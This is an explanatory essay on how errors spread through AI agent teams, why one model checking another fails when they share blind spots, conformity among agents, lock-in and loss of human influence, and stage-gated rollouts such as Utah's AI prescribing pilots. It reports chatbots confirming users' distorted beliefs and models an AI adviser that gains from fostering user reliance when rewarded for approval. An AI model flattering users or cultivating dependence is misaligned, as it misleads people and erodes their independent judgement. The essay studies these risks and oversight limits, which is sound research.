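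How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two systems with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 10% in one system and 16% in the other. A company that can check only one agent closely should probably check the one whose output the others read.

Errors spread through more work when they were corrected later. When someone intervened at the second step, about one round of work contained the error, compared with nearly four rounds at the sixth step. Xie and colleagues interpret this as growing resistance to correction. But they measured how much faulty work had piled up before the correction, which would increase with delay in almost any system, so the result doesn't show whether agents become harder to persuade.

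### Do teams make more errors than one agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents that had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks covering web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software engineering and command-line work. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and even the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier.

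There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

Kim and colleagues report two measures of error amplification. The trace-level measure uses the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. It was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

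The larger figure cannot mean that teams failed seventeen times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed at more than half of the tasks. On average, single agents completed 47% of tasks, centralised teams 46% and independent teams 37%.

The figure of 17.2 reflects the lack of any check that catches mistakes before they enter the final answer. It is not evidence that errors spread from agent to agent either, because the agents in an independent team never read each other's work. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict team performance.

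The type of task mattered far more. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately. They scored 50% lower on Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the last and the agents used much of their budget on messages. Adding agents can make a system worse, but the spread of errors is only one possible reason.

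Passing work along a chain can remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing a new answer. They scored the answers for hallucination, meaning plausible claims that the evidence does not support. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have dropped doubtful claims, along with some true ones.

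These results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' model, in which errors grow or shrink depending on how often agents correct them. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could improve the answer at every step. Agents that treat an earlier answer as settled and move on to the next task, as in the manufacturer's supply chain, have much less chance to correct it.

### One misinformed agent, or all of them

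*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ErrPropBench-10, an error propagation benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten sets. Three sets require combining facts from several documents, and the other seven cover subjects such as the Roman Empire, DNA and black holes. The researchers run the same team of agents twice on each question, once normally and once with an error planted in the material. They then compare the two runs at every agent to see where the error grew, shrank or disappeared. The final answer alone would not show this, since a team can be right because no agent adopted the error or because a later agent repaired it.

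The benchmark accompanies a model called REPA, which estimates how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these estimates to predict the effect on the whole team. REPA's ranking of conditions by sensitivity to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the benchmark's ten sets. A simpler method that went straight from the planted error to the final answer had a correlation of 0.47. REPA predicted the size of the effects less accurately than their order.

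Yu and colleagues also compared giving a factual error to one agent with giving it to every agent through their shared instructions. They used one of the multi-document question sets, three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen and six kinds of team. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did.

Misinforming every agent is a larger disturbance, so some difference is to be expected. But the small effect of misinforming one agent suggests that teams can often absorb an isolated error if the other agents still have correct information. This makes the sources that many agents share, such as instructions, databases and underlying models, at least as important as the messages between them.

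### When the checker has the same blind spot

Correlated failure means that many systems fail in the same way at once, usually because they share a model, training data or instructions. It can happen even if the systems never communicate. Such failures undermine the common practice of using one AI model to check another.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose two models each judge a set of false claims, and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. If r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

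p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case, the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so both accept 5% and the weaker model adds no protection. Each model's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

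Several studies have found that different models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports that, across more than 350 models, two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. One pair from different companies agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection.

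AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although on different questions.

Asking more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading models whose votes together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

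Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested fifteen open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different company.

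People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is more. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the test misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a well-trained model is more likely to fail in this way.

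### Conformity and false consensus

Agents can also reach the same wrong answer by copying each other. Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish two routes to false consensus, in which a group of agents agrees on a wrong conclusion. The agents may start with the same wrong answer because their models are alike, or they may start with different answers and move towards what seems to be the majority view.

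A check that hides the agents' answers from each other until all have voted would prevent copying, but it would not correct a blind spot they already share. An outside source of evidence, such as a measurement or a person who has read the original documents, could help with both problems.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic psychology experiment to measure copying. They showed each of twelve open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed fellow participants. On average, the models dropped their own answer for the group's 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when told to reason before answering.

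Even meaningless group labels affected conformity. It averaged 16.7% when the seven participants were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. In human experiments, one person who gives the right answer makes it much easier for others to resist the majority, but this did not work reliably for the models. When a dissenter from another group gave the right answer, conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4%. Adding a single critic to a team of agents might therefore help less than a manager would expect.

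These experiments also help show why capability limits could move β in either direction. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more on tasks they were less able to solve. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 41% of the time, while no other model exceeded 17%. This suggests that restricting people to weaker agents could make errors spread more easily. On the other hand, the largest model Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every arrangement, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the same error. More capable models may be better at resisting their neighbours but no better at detecting an error that every agent shares.

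### From teams of agents to whole societies

Most of this evidence comes from very small groups. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to five agents, and Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that conformity stayed between 55% and 65% as groups grew from ten agents to forty. But the dissenting agents had instructions to fit in, so the level itself means little, and forty agents are still far fewer than an economy might contain.

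The 2025 study by Reid and colleagues considers only agents under one organisation, which can decide which agents read each other's output and add a check where one is missing. Nobody has that kind of control over a society. In an economy, the connections change as firms switch suppliers, and no single body sees them all. But societies also have courts, journalists, competitors and customers who complain, all of which can correct errors and are missing from the laboratory teams.

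How well those corrections work depends partly on how independent they remain. Suppose an insurer, its regulator and a claimants' charity all use agents built on the same model. If the model misreads a certain kind of medical report, the insurer might refuse valid claims, the regulator might find nothing wrong and the charity might advise people not to appeal. The three organisations would appear to confirm each other's judgement even if they had never communicated.

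Experiments with people give partial evidence about how this might work in societies. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), researchers varied the share of AI agents in groups that had to agree on common ways of describing things. With few agents, people led the group to agreement. A moderate share disrupted agreement, and with a high share the group agreed again, but on the agents' more abstract expressions. People at first resisted expressions from partners they thought were AI, then gradually accepted them. People in these groups lost influence over the result even though no one had made a mistake.

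Groups made up only of AI agents are a poor substitute for human groups. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that agent groups overstated how often people reach agreement when they discuss a logic puzzle. Simulated societies could therefore exaggerate how readily real people would conform. The human agreement rate itself ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how the researchers scored the discussions.

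A more basic problem is that most of these experiments define an error as a false claim or a wrong answer, and much of gradual disempowerment involves neither. A supermarket chain that replaces its buyers with AI agents because the agents negotiate lower prices may be calculating correctly, and so may every rival that follows. A checker that compared each decision with the facts would find nothing to correct, so even a very high δ would not affect this part of the process.

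## When does a loss of human influence become hard to reverse?

The supermarket chain that replaced its buyers with AI agents could hire buyers again next year, as long as experienced buyers still exist, suppliers will still negotiate with them and the directors can afford the cost. Lock-in begins when such conditions disappear. Discussions of lock-in often merge three conditions that need different evidence and different remedies:

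- A persistent error is a mistake that survives because nobody notices or corrects it.
- A costly dependence is an arrangement that people could end, but only at great expense.
- A loss of the power to reverse means that people who want to end an arrangement have no practical way to do so.

Suppose a government uses AI agents to assess claims for housing support, and the agents wrongly treat irregular earnings as a sign of fraud. The error could last for years if nobody reviews refused claims, but a programmer might fix it in an afternoon once someone found it. If the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, returning to human assessment could take years even if everyone wanted it. And if ministers can safely ignore the claimants and voters who want the caseworkers back, those claimants and voters have lost the power to reverse the change.

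A costly dependence need not involve a mistake. Modern cities could not give up electricity without disaster, and few residents would want to.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed how errors could persist through a feedback loop between people and chatbots. Developers train a chatbot on what people write, people consult it, and their revised opinions become training data for the next version. A user may mistake the chatbot's repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation.

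In one mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each round, every person makes a new, imprecise measurement and hears the adviser's estimate, which the adviser builds from everyone's stated beliefs. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's estimate a weight of λ₂. The group settles on the true number if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but not if it is greater than 1.

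This product measures how much a belief grows on its way from the people to the adviser and back, much like the growth threshold for errors among agents. Each round of measurements adds about the same amount of evidence, but above the threshold, old beliefs grow stronger each time they pass through this loop and soon outweigh anything new that people observe. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

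The result assumes that people never realise the adviser is repeating their own views, and that the weights do not shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less in a larger group. If the adviser gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the adviser more than their own evidence.

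Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 language-model agents, which discussed four contentious topics from Reddit through a shared adviser. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. The simulation included no new evidence on the topics, so it could not show whether the agents would have resisted such evidence.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a public website over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety,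 but only two were statistically significant. People who write about a narrower range of ideas may also still be able to change their minds.

### Reliance in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most direct evidence on how people hand their judgement to AI. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

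One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The scales measured how much a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, how far the user handed over moral judgements, and how far they handed over actions that express personal values, such as writing to a partner. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test because each scale has only four levels.

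| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential on any scale, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential on any scale, software development | below 1% |

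Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In the typical case, the user looked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on it. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025. They could not tell whether behaviour had changed or a different mix of people had started leaving ratings.

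Users rated these conversations more positively than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they appeared to have acted against their values. This could help errors persist, because a person who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to complain, and a company that trains its models on her approval may reinforce the behaviour that misled her.

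The study provides little evidence about society as a whole. It covers one company's consumer product and analyses each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone became more reliant over months or could have stopped. It also defines disempowerment in terms of a person's beliefs, judgements and actions, so a well-informed citizen who acts on her values would count as fully empowered even if every institution ignored her.

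### Lost skills

Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. But that skill may matter a great deal if the satellites fail. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly over worries about cyberattacks. Bringing it back was fairly easy because people who could teach it were still around.

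*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how reliance might build up on an AI system that can only give advice. A driver may check the recommended route at first, stop checking because it is usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone. In the model, reliance is the fraction of behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, reliance loses a fraction d of its current level through disuse and gains a fraction g of the remaining distance to full reliance, so it settles at g/(g + d). If g is 0.1 and d is 0.05, the driver ends up following the advice two-thirds of the time.

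If the adviser then stops encouraging reliance, reliance halves in about 14 rounds. So reliance alone never becomes permanent in this model, as long as d is above zero. But Oberman notes that the model leaves out the decline of unaided skill. A driver who has forgotten the roads, for example, cannot become independent just by wanting to.

The model also shows why an adviser might encourage reliance. If developers reward it for users' approval, it benefits from building reliance only when the relationship lasts long enough for the gains to outweigh the effort. In Oberman's worked example, building reliance is the best strategy over sixteen rounds but not over fifteen.

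### Systems rebuilt around AI

Organisations that adopt AI change more than their staffing. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how they redesign dashboards around a model's output, let procedures for unusual cases lapse and connect other software that expects machine-generated input. Each change makes sense once the system is in place, but it also makes the system harder to remove.

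Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices change which later choices are worthwhile. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the classic account. In one of its examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user, so later users choose it too. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if the same people had chosen it.

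Switching also becomes harder with time. To get the next user to choose B, a government would have to offer a subsidy of just over 6 at the start, 11 after fifty adoptions of A and 16 after a hundred. In Arthur's main model, people with different tastes arrive in random order, and a run of early adopters can decide which technology wins. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who would naturally prefer the other choose it.

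Arthur was not writing about AI, but human work may be in a worse position than his technology B, which keeps its original value while it goes unused. But if few employers want human caseworkers, colleges may stop training them and software suppliers may stop making tools for them, so the human option gets worse as the AI option improves.

Two of Arthur's assumptions may make lock-in more likely in his model than in practice. His users consider only what each technology is worth to them today, and nobody owns either technology. An owner who expected B to win eventually could sell it at a loss for a while. A government could similarly subsidize a human service to keep it running if it saw the problem early and was willing to pay.

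### People who benefit from the new arrangement

Once an agency depends on an AI system, some people would also lose out if the agency stopped using it. The supplier of the housing agency's software would lose its contract, and managers would lose the savings they had promised. A claimant who gets an answer in minutes might not want to wait weeks for a caseworker. The supplier also has much more at stake than any single voter, so it has more reason to spend money opposing the change.

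Kulveit and colleagues note that some people with close personal relationships with AI systems are trying to reduce the stigma around such relationships. The people who depend most on an arrangement may therefore be among those who defend it, which fits the high ratings that users gave to disempowering conversations.

Such opposition makes reversal harder but seldom impossible. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, yet many countries eventually banned smoking in workplaces. Opponents of smoking lost many political battles, but they could still win later ones because they could still vote, sue and publish research.

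### Institutions that no longer need consent

People's influence over institutions would weaken if those institutions stopped needing their cooperation. Tax collection, for example, depends mostly on people paying voluntarily, since no state could force everyone to pay. People can also protest or revolt as a last resort. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the most abusive past systems relied on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A state that no longer needed people's taxes or police work, and could predict protests before they grew, would face much weaker limits.

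This would matter most if the other institutions that might restrain the state had also weakened, as in the account where economy, state and culture weaken one another.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, considered how long an institution could last if it were run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AGI could store exact copies of its goals, compare them to detect changes and restore any altered copy. They concluded that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, unless an outside force stopped it.

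This argument concerns what would be feasible, and it depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they receive. It best fits an institution designed to be permanent, whereas nobody plans gradual disempowerment. Still, a government whose officials and police were mostly software would lose some of the same sources of change, because software does not retire and might never refuse an order.

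Companies now often replace their AI models within months, and each replacement is a chance to change how an institution behaves. That helps only if people outside the company can influence the replacement, or can at least choose another supplier.

### Two models and their assumptions

Two recent papers use mathematics to argue that AI could cause irreversible disempowerment. Their results are best treated as illustrations, because the important conclusions follow closely from their assumptions.

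*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models a government's capacity to question and change AI recommendations. Each year this capacity, C, changes to

C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U).

In Sahoo's model, if the government delegates all its decisions to AI and human capacity goes unused, that capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo estimates that it passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other rates of loss.

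Sahoo considers the result robust because capacity crosses the threshold in every scenario. But the equation has no term for hiring, training or rebuilding, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. If it keeps shrinking by at least a fixed percentage, it will eventually fall below any threshold above zero. Sahoo also reports that redesigning government institutions would lead to recovery, which this equation cannot produce.

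The annual rates of loss have weak support as well. One source for the decay of unused skills is the psychology paper *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests it found no such decay. Sahoo's historical test uses a fall in inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Even if the spending is classified correctly, a smaller budget doesn't show that the government had lost the ability to rebuild, and most of the period came before governments made much use of modern AI.

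Shu and Wei model who controls a system of people and AI. They score each participant, whether a person, institution or AI system, by multiplying the rate at which it makes decisions by the impact and reach of those decisions and by the share that take effect without any real chance of reversal. In their model, the participant with the highest score is in control. They assume that work flows towards the most useful participant and that handling more work makes a participant more useful, so work concentrates in a few efficient AI systems.

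Under their main theorem, people stay in control if AI systems meet three conditions. The systems must have no authority over irreversible decisions, have no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or large computer clusters, and expand their own powers only at a small, externally approved rate. The conclusion nearly restates these conditions. The limit on expansion may also be too weak, since even slow growth has no upper limit over unlimited time.

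The theorem fits a danger from one powerful system better than a danger from many. Suppose a ministry scores 10 and each of a thousand AI systems scores 1. The ministry would count as in control because it has the highest score, although the AI systems together score a hundred times as much. The rule about irreversible decisions has a similar gap. A thousand decisions to replace a caseworker could each be easy to reverse, but reversing all of them might be very hard. Shu and Wei describe this kind of gradual erosion, but their theorem assumes that the boundaries hold.

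Researchers still need to calibrate the model with data from particular industries. One practical way to apply it could be to measure how often people overrule AI recommendations in fields such as finance and software operations.

### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for culture and politics as well as the economy. Cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI and the depth of people's relationships with AI systems. Political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and how much votes and other democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They also suggest tracking AI's part in lobbying, which could show whether economic influence is turning into influence over the state.

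Most of these indicators are better at measuring how much influence people have now than whether they could regain lost influence. Two countries might automate the same share of their tax administration while only one kept enough trained officials to take over. A fall in the rate at which people overrule AI is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the recommendations have improved or that reviewers have given up.

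Labour's share of income has a much longer record than most of these indicators. In recent years, employees' pay and benefits have made up about half of US gross domestic income.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share near 60%, using a different set of statistics that also counts part of what self-employed people earn as payment for work. The gap between their figure and this one therefore does not mean that labour has lost ten percentage points since their estimate.

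The figure could mislead in other ways:

- Gross income includes money that merely replaces worn-out or outdated equipment. Computer chips age quickly, so a boom in data centres can lower labour's share without making owners much richer.
- Labour's share can fall while pay rises, if profits rise faster. Trade and weaker competition between companies can also lower it without any help from AI.
- Employee pay includes the salaries of top executives. A steady share could therefore hide a loss of bargaining power among most workers.

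Even a perfect measure of labour's share of income would not show how much control people have. A long decline would be consistent with the argument that institutions need people less and less, but it would not show that people had lost the power to respond, for instance by voting for higher taxes on profits.

### Societies have reversed harmful dependence before

Societies have often escaped dependence that looked very hard to end. Nearly every country once relied on leaded petrol, and the last to sell it for cars stopped in 2021, about fifty years after the first governments began to restrict it. The European Union bought more than 40% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021 and about 15% in 2023, though households and companies paid much higher energy bills in between. Both cases involved expensive equipment, long-standing habits and powerful interests.

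This is a strong objection to treating every costly dependence as lock-in, because a visible enough harm can make people accept costs they had ruled out. Reversal also doesn't have to restore the old arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilisation could recover from collapse without rebuilding the same institutions. Similarly, the housing agency could keep its AI agents and still restore human influence if it trained enough caseworkers to review and overrule decisions.

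But these successes depended on conditions that AI might weaken. Substitutes existed, engineers knew how to use them, and governments had reasons to respond to the people being harmed, whose work and taxes they needed. History therefore gives good grounds for optimism about ending a harmful dependence, but much weaker grounds once people have lost their leverage.

The evidence for the path from error to lock-in is strongest for its first steps. Experiments show that groups of AI agents can keep and spread mistakes, and real conversations show that some people hand important judgements to AI. There are many historical examples of expensive dependence and of interest groups that defend it, although few yet involve AI. It is much less clear how often the use of AI will turn a mistake or a habit into that kind of dependence.

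The claim that costly dependence on AI can become dependence people have no power to end rests mainly on argument. States that live on oil revenue offer partial support, but they still need many people's cooperation, and Norway shows that such a state can remain democratic. Smaller cases could provide more direct evidence. For example, a city council might vote to end an automated service and find that it can't because it lacks staff, records or another supplier. That would show a loss of control at the local level, even if the national government could still intervene.

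## How do stage gates work, and what do they miss?

A city council can avoid getting stuck with an automated service if it checks for spare staff, usable records and a second supplier before it expands the service. If it refuses to expand until it has them, it is using a stage gate. A complete gate has five parts:

- a proposed next step, such as moving from one district to the whole city
- the evidence that the people running the project must produce first
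- a judge, who may be a manager, a regulator or an outside expert
- a set of possible decisions: advance, repeat the stage, hold, or withdraw the system
- a way back to the previous arrangement if the next step goes badly

A plan for going back to working without the AI systems is easy to neglect because nobody needs it while things go well. But a judge who knows that withdrawing the systems would leave the city without a service will be reluctant to order it, even on strong evidence.

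### From product development to drug trials

Organisations first used gates mainly to control spending. By the 1960s NASA was dividing projects into phases, with a review before each one. In the 1980s Robert Cooper, a management researcher who studied why new products fail, developed a version for companies and called it Stage-Gate. At each gate, managers compare the project's results with criteria they chose in advance, then approve the project, cancel it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Later stages cost more, so an early gate can stop a bad idea before the company has spent much on it.

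Drug trials use gates to limit how many people a bad drug can hurt. In the United States, a phase 1 trial usually involves fewer than 100 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 up to about 3,000. The company needs good results from one phase to justify the next. Regulators keep collecting reports of harm after the drug goes on sale, because some harms are too rare to show up among 3,000 people.

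### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses gates to decide how far AI may replace doctors in routine prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to a year, if the agency that regulates the field agrees, and can extend the waiver twice. Nolla Health launched a pilot under this arrangement in autumn 2026 with an app that prescribes skin treatments for milder acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

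*Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software passed to a person.

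ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with one doctor at first, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. Lund's version is probably more reliable because it matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious harm to patients, and written approval from the state. The AI must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks certain patients, such as anyone who is pregnant. The rules for returning to an earlier stage are unusually clear. The company must report a serious failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time.

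Returning to full review depends on having enough doctors. Suppose the AI wrote 100,000 prescriptions a month and two doctors had to check each one, taking three minutes apiece. The checks would take 10,000 hours a month, or about sixty doctors working full time. Returning to full review is easy with 500 patients, but it might be impossible at short notice in a much larger service under the same rule.

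An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions, led to a dispute about who should judge it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board could only advise, and although it has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals, state officials still make the decision. The AI office's goals include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

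The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that in such pilots human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Utah intends this change, because the pilot would save little time if doctors had to check everything indefinitely. Whether the change is reasonable depends on how much the early results can prove.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an AI system handles n independent cases without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

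(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. But 500 cases without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 6,000 failures per million uses. A target of 95% agreement leaves even more uncertainty. If doctors disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%.

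Utah's Doctronic pilot, which covers 192 drugs according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, had a related problem. The pilot could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, even if only ten were for a particular group of drugs. Ten clean results would be very little evidence about that group. The state seems to have noticed this, and it now requires 250 renewals within each group before that group can advance.

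Bad systems can also pass small trials by luck. One that seriously harmed 1% of patients would get through 100 cases without serious harm 37% of the time. If a company retested the unchanged system on new patients, it would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If ten companies each submitted a system this bad, there would be a 99% chance that at least one passed. A regulator who sets an acceptable risk for each application may therefore accept a much larger risk overall.

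The calculation assumes that cases are independent and resemble future use. Suppose 500 cases came in groups of ten similar patients, such as people with the same skin tone and phone camera, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.2. They would carry about as much information as 179 independent cases (500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the upper bound would rise to about 1.7%. If the cases don't resemble future use, adding more of them doesn't help. Tests on young, healthy volunteers, however many, would not show how the app treats a patient with an unusual illness.

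Later sampling is much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If 1,000 prescriptions a month include two dangerous mistakes that nobody reports, a random 10% sample misses both 81% of the time.

For mild acne, this may be a sensible trade, though the same evidence would be far too weak for a decision that could kill a patient. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments for the skin, and patients can message a doctor for free. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, so the company has a reason to care about harms too rare for the trial to find.

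### Permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars have a harder version of the same problem, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. That would take a hundred test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, more than twelve years. Regulators have to allow driverless cars on the road before this evidence exists, and collect much of it afterwards.

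California uses a series of permits as stage gates for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering a driverless service to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

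Two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. It concluded that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The case shows that a regulator can reverse an earlier approval, but this reversal caused the city little disruption because buses, taxis and private cars still carried almost everyone.

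A different kind of failure happened in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams. Each car was following a cautious procedure that works well when only a few cars need help.

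### Why perfect parts can make a bad whole

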